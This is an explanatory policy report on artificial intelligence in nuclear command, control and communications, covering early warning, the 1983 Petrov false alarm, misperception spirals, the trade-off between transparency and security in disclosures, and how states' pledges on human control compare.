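# Transparency and confidence-building measures for AI in nuclear forces

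## How nuclear command works and why rivals misread automation in it

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the people, sensors, computers, links and procedures a state uses to watch for a nuclear attack, help its leader decide what to do and send launch orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons, of which the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five as nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States); the other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Command systems have used computers since the 1950s, and armed forces are now adding artificial intelligence to these systems or to the networks that feed them. Rivals can count missile silos by satellite but cannot see software, so they have to guess how much of the work machines do. Confidence-building measures, such as declarations, notifications, expert talks and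 hotlines, are meant to make those guesses less dangerous.

The United States publishes far more about its nuclear command system than other nuclear-armed states do, and outsiders can follow only the American chain in much detail. They must largely infer how closely the Russian or Chinese chain resembles it.

### Rules and learned models

In February 2025, thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks met in Washington to discuss AI in nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), distinguishes three kinds of software called AI. "Classic" AI follows rules that programmers wrote. Machine learning finds patterns in training data and adjusts to them. Generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, produces new text or images. The difference between classic AI and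 machine learning matters most for nuclear command. An engineer can read and check a rule, but a learned model's behaviour depends on its training examples, and nobody can be sure how it will handle an event unlike any of them.

The participants reported that AI is already used in parts of American NC3, mainly early warning and signal processing. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees no sign that the United States or any other nuclear-armed government plans to build AI straight into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. He is a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, so he was not writing as an outsider. Most likely, the participants counted rule-based software as AI and he did not. If so, one government could honestly say that its early-warning system contains no AI while another honestly described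 the same system as full of it.

### From the sensor to the launch

American satellites first detect a missile launch from the infrared heat of its exhaust plume, and minutes later ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and England pick up the missile itself. US practice calls for both kinds of evidence, on the reasoning that a fault that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the automation of detection back to the 1950s, when the SAGE air-defence computers turned radar returns into aircraft tracks. The first missile-warning radars filtered out clutter automatically, and by the 1970s warning satellites used automated recognition of infrared signatures to tell plumes from background.

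Developers are also bringing machine learning to early warning. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The aim is to reduce false tracks, but Agahi's account doesn't show that the software is in service. The Space Force's Space Systems Command also writes that missile tracking and interceptors must be integrated with AI, but it is describing a planned missile defence. Outsiders can easily confuse early warning with missile defence because the upgraded early-warning radars serve both.

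The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way. In October 2025, the incoming head of US Strategic Command described each command's role in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, published as *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command, provides aerospace warning, Space Command manages the sensors, and Strategic Command runs nuclear operations. Officers meet in a series of secure conferences. The first examines the warning data, a second coordinates the response if the signs of attack grow stronger, and a last one oversees the sending of orders. In 1979 a training tape produced a false warning at NORAD, and the first conference ended without escalating to the second.

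People still interpret the data at this stage, though Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans in September 2026 for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find links that analysts might miss. Hays points out that the main warning satellites have passed a strict nuclear certification, but many of the newer and cheaper ones have not. Nobody has settled how much weight data from the uncertified satellites should carry when the sources are combined.

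Someone then has to advise the leader. An American president chooses among pre-planned strikes, and Strategic Command can tailor others during a crisis. Decision support means software that sorts information, estimates outcomes or suggests options for the person who decides. Public claims about it go well beyond its documented use. Hays, for example, describes hypothetical tools that might simulate an adversary's reactions in near real time. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making and would keep a human "in the loop". That phrase means that an action cannot go ahead until a person approves it, but not that the person is well informed. Salem, in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*, reports that in the summer of 2026 Cotton's successor, Correll, listed the modernisation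 of NC3 and the integration of AI among the Pentagon's current tasks. Listing both does not show that AI is being integrated into NC3.

Scharre and Depp (2026) judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that AI plays a part in that decision. Shanahan worries that AI could affect it less visibly, because AI in ordinary surveillance and intelligence systems can shape what a leader believes is happening, and the leader may not know it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would make that worse. Scharre and Depp note a related use of AI by the Pentagon, which has used it to support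 intelligence analysis and planning for its operations in Iran.

To order a strike, the president proves his identity with codes from a card he keeps on or near him. The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted text, and the crews check it against sealed codes they already hold. Participants at the Washington meeting thought AI could help verify identities and signals, but no one has reported such a system in service.

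The message travels by several routes at the same time, including satellite links, ultra-high-frequency radio and very-low-frequency signals from aircraft that trail long wire antennas. The very-low-frequency signals penetrate seawater, so a submarine can receive an order without surfacing. Much of this signalling is automatic. The one AI project inside NC3 that Scharre and Depp mention is for cybersecurity, so it defends the network and does not choose which messages are sent.

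At the end of the chain, missile crews validate the order, and two people must act together to carry it out. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only with the right code. The locks' designers wanted them to slow the process down, which conflicts with the purpose of software built for speed. There is no public evidence that the American system uses AI at this step. Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built, is the known case of machinery that can pass on launch orders when the leadership is destroyed or cut off.

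Rule-based automation has long been used throughout the warning half of the chain. Machine learning is in development for detection and data fusion, with some work on network defence. AI advice to a president in a nuclear crisis remains a proposal, and AI launch authority remains a fear. This summary is tidier than the reality, because NC3 has no clear boundary. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more military networks feed into them.

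### Launch on warning and the alarm of September 1983

The whole sequence, from detection through the conferences to the transmission of orders, has to fit within the missile's flight time. Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for missiles fired from submarines or from within the region. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

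A state under nuclear attack can launch on warning, before any warhead has landed, launch after the first detonations, or ride out the attack and retaliate with what survives. Launch on warning appeals to a state with missiles in fixed silos, because an enemy knows where the silos are and might destroy them. A state with a secure second-strike capability, meaning forces and command links that could survive a first attack and still retaliate, has less need to launch on warning. The United States deliberately does not say which option it would choose, and its plans contain elements of all three.

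Under a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm could start a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of an American missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars, which would have detected the missiles within minutes, detected nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

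Calling Petrov "the man who saved the world" overstates his role. He had no authority to launch anything, his superiors could also have waited for the radars, and much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later. But the episode does show that the check came from his judgment. The software had worked as its designers intended on a scene they had not foreseen, and Petrov's best reason for doubt, that the attack made no military sense, was not in the data.

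Modern AI would quite possibly have done better, because machine learning is good at narrow recognition tasks such as telling reflections from rocket plumes. Agahi describes proposals to use it to compare a suspected launch with known infrared signatures and to spot failing sensors. But Petrov's judgement about what a nuclear first strike would look like is much harder to automate, and nobody has a record of real ones to train a model on.

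Views also differ on whether automation would give leaders more time to decide. Hays argues that clearer warning data could let them confer for longer. Some participants at the Washington meeting feared that fast analysis would instead encourage fast decisions and use up the minutes it had saved. Both outcomes are plausible. Which one occurs depends more on a state's procedures than on its software, and rivals cannot see either one.

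### How each side talks itself into less time

Suppose that state B adds software to its warning system and state A is watching.

1. A can photograph B's silos and radars, but the photographs show nothing about the code.
2. A also has B's public statements, and they are vague. A promise to "accelerate" decisions could mean quicker paperwork or a quicker launch.
3. A's planners expect to pay more for guessing too low than for guessing too high, so they guess high. The Federation of American Scientists warns that states may come to believe that a rival has connected automated launch to its early warning.
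4. Fearing a faster opponent, A cuts its own reaction time. It might lean harder on launch on warning, automate more of its own chain, or adopt predelegation, which means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions.
5. B sees the higher readiness but not the fear behind it, and goes through the same reasoning about A.

Both rivals now have less time to catch a false alarm like the one in 1983, and this can happen even if neither has put AI anywhere near a launch. Shanahan likewise writes that the mere perception of AI integration could be destabilising.

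There is some evidence that the early steps are happening. In August 2026 Correll warned that AI may let adversaries speed up their targeting, leaving less time for decisions and raising the risk of escalation, according to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. He was discussing cyberattacks and targeting rather than automated launch, but the worry about a faster opponent is the same. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British government, found that non-nuclear command systems are becoming faster, more connected and more vulnerable, which can increase the risk of miscalculation in a crisis.

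The later steps of the spiral remain hypothetical, as there is no documented case of a state shortening its nuclear reaction time because of AI in a rival's command system. The specialists in Washington also asked whether anything China did with AI in its nuclear command should change America's own analysis. If a government can conclude that a rival's use of AI doesn't change its analysis, the spiral stops at the fourth step. That conclusion is much easier to reach for a state whose submarines would survive a first strike than for one that fears losing most of its missiles in the first half hour.

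### What a confidence-building measure is

Through confidence-building measures, states exchange information or keep in contact so that they misjudge each other less, usually without accepting limits or inspections. These measures act on the second and third steps of the spiral, where a cautious planner has to interpret vague evidence. For example, a state that gives notice of a test launch can still test as often as it likes, but its neighbour is less likely to mistake the test for an attack.

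Arms control is different because it limits weapons. New START, the last treaty to cap the American and Russian strategic arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Verification is how the parties check that the limits are being kept, and under New START it included up to 18 on-site inspections a year. The treaty also required regular data exchanges, which built some confidence as a by-product.

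Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, without a binding cap.

Renewing New START would not have settled the question of AI. Inspectors can count the warheads on a missile, but software is harder to check because it can change overnight while the bunker around it looks the same, and no government is likely to open its launch network to a rival's engineers. This is a good part of the case for beginning with measures that do not depend on inspection. The Washington group recommended starting talks with confidence-building measures and shared terminology before trying anything more ambitious. Terminology needs work even within the United States,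 where specialists do not yet describe their own early-warning system in the same words.

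## Weighing what a disclosure reassures against what it gives away

Before a government decides how to reassure a rival, it has to decide how much the rival may learn. Suppose state B could prove to state A that every B launch order passes through a human officer. A's planners would have less reason to fear that a machine could launch without human approval. But a convincing proof would probably also show where that officer sits and which links reach the post, and A could use that information for targeting.

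### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to limit their arms because letting the other side check for cheating would also let it see too much. They call this the transparency-security trade-off. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can always prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side look.

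In their model, B could secretly build new arms and A wants to prevent it. In any period B's effort succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, A detects it with probability τ, and B can raise τ by accepting inspectors or overflights or by reporting data. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone notices at once if B succeeds, so the chance that cheating comes to light in a given period is λ + τ(1 − λ). With λ at 0.1 and τ at 0.5, for example, it is 0.55. B will keep to a deal if

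δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the most A can offer B for complying, G is what B would gain by getting the arms instead of facing punishment, k is the cost of building them, and δ discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

The inequality sets a minimum for τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement. B won't open up if A would learn so much about B's forces that A would do better to attack or outbuild B than to honour the deal. A deal that relies on B's openness is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum.

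Whether a disclosure reassures more than it gives away depends largely on which other secrets are found alongside what the other side wants to check. For example, inspectors could monitor a ban on producing bomb-grade material at a fairly small number of large plants. To monitor a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would have to search many military bases for work that is quick, small-scale and easy to pass off as conventional explosives testing.

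Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War, even though it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, because it believed the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreement of those years covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers limited arms that each side could monitor by itself. These three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though that figure does not show how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

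Confidence-building measures set no limits, so there is no cheating to detect and even a small disclosure can provide some reassurance. There is still a maximum that a state can safely disclose, and for nuclear command it is low, because the same network holds the codes, the links and the locations of the people who use them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) make the more general point in *Dual Use Deception* that when armed forces have deeply integrated a technology into their systems, proving how they use it can expose their other capabilities.

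The model's assumption that everyone notices B's success doesn't hold for software. An automated launch path could exist in a command network for years without outsiders knowing, and A would have to rely on monitoring alone.

### When states reveal a secret

Some military capabilities work only while the enemy doesn't know about them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Americans needed years to recover some of the ability. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) uses the case to show that a state must reveal a capability for it to deter anyone, but that revealing it may stop it from working.

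Officials deciding whether to disclose a capability could ask whether it is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. In the early 1980s the United States allegedly had a programme called CANOPY WING for interfering with Soviet command systems, including nuclear ones. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so Washington kept the programme secret. In 1983 the Reagan administration revealed intercepts of Soviet air-defence communications after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept low-level voice traffic was hardly unique, and Soviet air defence was too rigid to overhaul its procedures quickly. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are more likely to signal a capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary may struggle to respond.

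Green and Long write about states that show strength in order to deter. A government that wants to reassure has to show that something, such as a launch program, does not exist, which it cannot do by putting it on display. Still, their two questions, whether a capability is unique and whether knowing about it helps an adversary, are useful for sorting possible disclosures. A rule that two people must act together to launch is not unique, and knowing about it gives an attacker little. But an attacker who had a list of the sensors that feed a warning model would know which data to corrupt. CANOPY WING shows that this fear is reasonable, since rivals do look for ways into each other's nuclear command.

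A state can reveal what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data, as Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145*, his review of Green and Long. The equivalent for nuclear command would be to describe who makes the decisions and keep the system's technical design secret.

Green and Long's work gives two reasons to doubt such partial disclosures. First, they recommend deception as a way to get the benefits of both secrecy and openness, and they describe how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth technology worked while feeding them false details about how. Governments that know this history will discount technical details that a rival volunteers. Second, they note that the United States divides knowledge of its secret programmes so finely that very few people know all of it, so an official who declares that no AI can launch a weapon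 may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

### Why a denial persuades so little

A statement is evidence only to the extent that an honest government is more likely to make it than a dishonest one. If both would make it just as readily, it is cheap talk, so the American general in *Dr. Strangelove* is sensible to call the Soviet doomsday machine "an obvious commie trick" when he hears about it. A costly signal is an action that would burden a state with something to hide more than a state without. If the burden would be the same for both, its size alone doesn't make the action persuasive.

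A government gives up little by denying automated launch, so the denial offers little reassurance. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm launching nuclear weapons but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

An invented example shows how little a denial might achieve. Suppose state A thinks there is a 20% chance that state B has an automated launch path, meaning a way for software to send a launch order without human approval. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B would deny having one if it did, and a 95% chance if it did not, since a few honest governments would rather say nothing about nuclear command. If B then issues a denial, A's estimate falls only from 20% to about 17%.

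In 1,000 such situations, B has the path in 200 and denies it in 160 of them. It has no path in the other 800 and denies having one in 760. A therefore hears 920 denials, of which 160, or about 17%, are false.

B now also agrees to brief A's officers on who must approve a launch order. A thinks B would agree to this with probability 0.6 if it did not have the path, but only 0.2 if it did, because B's officers would then have to keep up a false story under questioning. A briefing would therefore accompany 32 of the 160 false denials and 456 of the 760 true ones. A's estimate of the probability that B has the path becomes 32 ÷ 488, or about 7%.

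The same calculation in odds shows how much each step contributes. A starts with odds of 200 to 800, or 0.25. The denial multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, and the briefing multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or 0.33. If B had given the briefing without issuing a denial, and A had not treated the missing denial as evidence, A's estimate would have been about 8%.

Refusals count as well:

- If B had refused to issue a denial, A would have had 40 cases with the path and 40 without, and its estimate would have risen to 50%. In this example, the denial matters mostly because its absence would have looked terrible.
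- If B had issued the denial but refused the briefing, the estimate would have risen from 17% to about 30% (128 ÷ 432). An honest state that turns down a briefing to protect its secrets ends up looking worse than if nobody had proposed one.

Even an honest B agrees only 60% of the time because transparency trades off against security. B could make the briefing less revealing, and an honest B might then agree 90% of the time. If a dishonest B still agreed only 20% of the time, A's estimate would fall to about 4%. But a vaguer briefing is easier to fake. If a dishonest B agreed 60% of the time, the estimate would be about 12%, which is worse for B than under the more revealing version. A briefing needs questions that an honest officer can answer without revealing much but a dishonest one would struggle to answer.

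Nobody knows the real probabilities. If A is hostile, it might assume that B would stage a briefing whether or not B had the path, and so learn nothing from it. A cautious planner might also keep preparing for automated launch at a probability of 7%, much as at 17%.

The calculation also depends on both sides meaning the same thing by an automated path. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He worries that the United States and China could use the same words to justify different levels of machine autonomy. In that case, both sides could truthfully deny having an automated path without answering the other's question.

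### Six things a state could disclose

A state could disclose anything from a one-sentence policy statement to the inner workings of a model. The entries below are judgements, since no government has published such a comparison.

| Disclosure | What it tells a rival | What it exposes to attack | Can it be private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What leaders intend, or want others to believe | Almost nothing | Yes, but a public promise is more embarrassing to break |
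| Approval procedure | Who must agree to an order, and at what point software advises them | Which people to deceive or cut off, if the briefing covers places and timings | Yes, officers can brief officers |
| Test standards | Which failures a state looks for and how strict it is | Little, unless it also shares results showing what fools the system | Yes, though some could be public |
| Incident record | How crews and software behave when something goes wrong | Old weaknesses, perhaps still unrepaired | Yes, and most governments would insist on it |
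| Architecture | Whether warning software connects to launch equipment | The links and sites most worth attacking | Only in rough outline |
| Model details | Less than it seems | How to trick the model or corrupt its data | Privacy does not help, because the rival is the threat |

A private disclosure to a rival keeps information from third countries, terrorists and the domestic press, but not from the rival, who is most likely to use it. So privacy helps most with the incident record, where much of the harm is embarrassment, and hardly at all with model details.

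Disclosing model details is also a poor choice because a state could hand over its model and still not prove how the model would behave in a crisis. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the physical measurements that inspectors use for nuclear weapons. Under a Cold War missile treaty, inspectors could tell two outwardly identical missiles apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Methods for examining the inside of a neural network are not yet mature enough to give evidence that experts in general would accept.

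Approval procedures and test standards offer the best balance between reassuring a rival and giving away sensitive information. By describing them, a state can show a rival something about how people use the software without revealing the layout of its network. A state with only a few missiles might judge even the approval procedures too revealing.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercise

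The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, made the most detailed attempt to develop such measures for AI, with State Department funding. For *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023) held roundtables, two workshops and a table-top exercise with officials from the State Department, the White House science office and the Pentagon, and with AI researchers, many of them safety specialists.

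In the exercise, players advised a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. The game added AI in stages. Players first decided whether to integrate it, then faced an adversary trying to match and outdo them. Later rounds introduced the fusion of several data streams, software that used the fused data to advise the leader, attacks on that software, and finally targeting.

The players trusted advice from humans more than advice from machines. Wehsener and colleagues did not measure the gap, and some players warned that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence. A tool meant to limit casualties caused little argument, but one that estimated the risk of escalation was far more controversial. Some players were willing to leave AI systems running in a crisis to test them but were not comfortable using them.

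The players also worried about how well the adversary had tested its systems. Sharing test methods could make a rival's warning software more reliable, which lowers everyone's risk of war, and would give both sides a common way to measure reliability, but sharing too much would help the rival build better military systems. Technical participants thought states could agree on open standards without revealing sensitive methods, which supports the favourable entry for test standards in the table. But players also feared data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the information a model learns from or receives, and nobody could say how they would rule it out. That is a good reason to keep data sources secret even while sharing standards.

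One suggestion from the exercise was to tell the adversary that the AI systems were still in research and development. A state could very easily make this claim, and one that had already fielded the systems would also have a strong reason to make it.

Technical and policy specialists also used the same words differently. AI researchers use "explainability" to mean techniques that make a model's output understandable, while many policymakers take it to mean that an expert can tell them how the model reached its conclusion. Two governments could agree to use only explainable AI and mean different things by it.

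Wehsener and colleagues sorted the measures that participants proposed into four groups:

- Renouncing or limiting AI in certain weapons and military systems, including nuclear command.
- Agreeing on standards for safe and responsible use.
- Improving hotlines and other crisis communication.
- Sharing knowledge and training officials.

An appendix sets out twelve scales across these groups, each running from less effort and international collaboration to more of both. The scale for human involvement in launch, for example, starts with an official's statement that a person will be in the loop, moves through options such as national declarations, bilateral commitments and UN working groups, and ends with a multilateral agreement requiring a person in the loop for certain systems. The scale for communication starts with an ambassador sending a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an incident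 and ends with a multilateral hotline between presidents.

The scales help a government plan by showing what it could do next, but they don't rank measures by how reassuring they would be. A multilateral declaration might take years to negotiate and still be about as easy for a dishonest state to sign as for an honest one, whereas a modest private briefing could change a rival's estimate much more. An agreement on test standards with inspections, which is at the demanding end of another scale, would be more persuasive, but mostly because of the inspections.

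The study also can't show what would reassure Moscow or Beijing. Wehsener and colleagues write that the discussion should ideally have included Chinese and Russian views, but that both governments had largely avoided talks on the risks that emerging technology poses to nuclear deterrence.

### Whether AI changes too fast for agreements

A government could accept all of this and still think disclosure is pointless because the technology will have changed by the time anyone agrees on what to disclose. Fujimoto and Benz relay a similar argument from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, that nuclear weapons developed over decades but AI may advance a good deal while diplomats are still negotiating. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. In *Can Washington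 and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) adds that fast innovation and uncertainty about future military advantages are likely to make great powers reluctant to accept any limits.

Perry World House replied in November 2026 that these obstacles are real but often overstated. It argues that what matters for reducing nuclear risk is how fast armed forces can absorb AI, and that they absorb it slowly because they have to fit it into training, doctrine and routine. An agreement reached now would cover capabilities that keep changing for years rather than months. It also sees an advantage in AI's commercial origins, because companies' standards and testing practices are already partly public and diplomats can refer to them more easily than to a classified programme.

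This reply is convincing for the core of nuclear command, where new equipment has to pass strict certification, but weaker for the surrounding intelligence systems. Lonergan writes that in the spring of 2026 a false AI-generated report nearly started a war between the United States and China during the American operation against Iran. If so, AI was already influencing how governments read a crisis while nuclear command was barely changing, and a briefing about launch procedures would not have covered that influence.

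The pace of change in AI also affects some disclosures much more than others. A description of a particular model could be out of date within months, but a rule that two officers must confirm a warning from separate sensors stays informative whatever software the sensors run. Rapid change is therefore a reason to disclose how people use AI rather than which AI they use, and a fairly weak argument against disclosing anything at all.

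The political scientist Justin Key Canfil offers a different explanation for why agreements come late. Perry World House cites his 2026 article *The Opacity Trap*, on why states wait to govern emerging technologies, when it discusses their wish to stay flexible early on. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a 2019 working paper revised in May 2026, he argues that secrecy itself causes the delay. A state that leads in a technology hides its work to keep others from copying it. But secrecy also makes it hard to judge who is ahead, so by the time the leader learns that a rival is catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in use. Canfil supports this with a formal model, cases on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and data on agreements since 1850. He finds that early control is politically attractive only to unusually far-sighted states that suspect their lead will be short.

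If Canfil is right, slow absorption does not solve the problem by itself. Two armed forces could each take ten years to bring AI into nuclear command without either knowing how far the other had got. Sharing some information early would reduce that uncertainty, but the leading state would have to give up some of the secrecy it relies on. Disclosing approval procedures is easier to accept than disclosing technical work, since a rival gains little by copying a two-officer rule.

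There is also disagreement about how exact the wording should be. Jiang wants a precise shared definition of human control, but Canfil (2026) argues in *Convergent Flexibility* that efforts to remove ambiguity from international law can make it harder to apply to new technologies. A text could meet both concerns by defining the human role closely (who approves a launch order, on what evidence, and with what power to refuse) and "AI" loosely, so that it still covers new kinds of software.

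## Declaring which functions stay human-only

A human-only function is a step in nuclear command that a state says no machine will perform. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some kind of human control over nuclear weapons, but none has publicly listed the steps in its chain of command that only people will perform. Their promises also differ more than the shared slogan "human in the loop" suggests.

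### The promises side by side

Most of the wording in the table comes from *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, last reviewed in July 2026. India's October statement comes from News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Who and when | Wording | Scope |
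|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Warning, advice and execution, where the state considers an action critical |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | The same, for both starting and ending nuclear use |
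| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Execution only |
| US national report, May 2026 | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop'", both for informing a presidential decision and for executing it | Warning, advice and execution, for starting or ending nuclear use |
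| Britain, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Political authority, with nothing specific on warning or advice |
| China, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Weapons, with no list of the relevant ones |
| Russia, 2026 national report (unofficial translation) | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | The whole field, but no particular step |
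| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Possibly more than the decision to launch |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | The decision only |
| Pakistan, comment on a UN resolution | supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | The decision only |
| Israel and North Korea | No entry in the Arms Control Association's comparison | None |

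The most important word in the three-country promise of 2022 is "informing", because it extends the promise to warning software, which informs a decision. The statement that Biden and Xi agreed on in 2024 does not cover such software, so a government could let a machine judge, unaided, whether missiles were on their way and still comply with it. The 2024 statement is narrower, but it has the advantage that China agreed to it.

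India and Pakistan have similar entries in the table, but Pakistan also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, which describes human control over "informing and executing" as especially crucial. Pakistan has therefore gone further than India on paper, although calling human control crucial is weaker than promising to maintain it. India's wording became looser during 2026, from "will remain" to "should be taken", but different people delivered the two statements, so the change may not be significant.

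None of these declarations excludes machines. Britain, France and the United States promise human involvement, but software could still do most of the work. Russia's wording gives people a "decisive role" in its nuclear forces, which may still leave every other role to machines.

### Whether Washington has kept its position

The Trump administration has kept the promise but changed its wording. The 2022 review required a person for "all actions critical to" informing and executing a decision. The 2026 report dropped those words and added "in all cases". Read literally, the older text requires a person at every critical action, while one person somewhere in each case might satisfy the newer one. There is no sign that the drafters wanted to loosen the commitment, and they may have thought "in all cases" was stronger. A rival's analyst, whose job is to err toward overestimating threats, could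 still notice the difference.

The national report matters more than such reports usually do because, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*, no new posture review will replace the 2022 text. The United States also told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference that it had held a voluntary side event to discuss the report, so other governments had at least one chance to ask about it.

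The Arms Control Association reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon was planning to revise its guidance on using nuclear weapons, with more emphasis on tactical weapons and limited strikes. A president with more options for limited strikes has more to compare in the same few minutes, which makes decision-support software more attractive. The promise about "informing" would then matter more than it did in 2022.

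### What the General Assembly asked states to publish

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, proposed by Mexico, is not legally binding. It opens with a demand that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI.

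The Assembly then urges nuclear-weapon states that haven't done so to publish policies and doctrines on two points:

- Command systems that integrate AI will remain subject to human control and oversight.
- Those systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

The policies should also "operationalize" these points, which means explaining how people exercise control. The Assembly asks states to inform relevant forums about their measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security", so governments can choose what to withhold. It also calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session. "Nuclear-weapon States" usually means only the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, so the other four nuclear-armed states could argue that the request to publish doesn't apply to them.

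No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States as voting against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, collected the reasons that governments gave:

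- Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the General Assembly before the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves.
- France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command.
- China abstained for a similar reason.
- Pakistan argued that the text missed risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose about them.

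They report no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea.

The complaint about benefits had some merit. The only benefits the Assembly mentions are for disarmament, such as better verification, and it doesn't mention that AI could catch a false alarm. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a machine transcript of the debate, Switzerland voted for the text but wished it had said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance of risks and opportunities. But the complaint doesn't explain why three governments voted no, since China had much the same complaint and abstained.

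The forum probably explains some of the American opposition. The United States voted for a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports that the delegation also called UN attempts to determine the future of AI a "gross violation of national sovereignty". The scope may have mattered too, since Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas the General Assembly demanded it over entire command systems.

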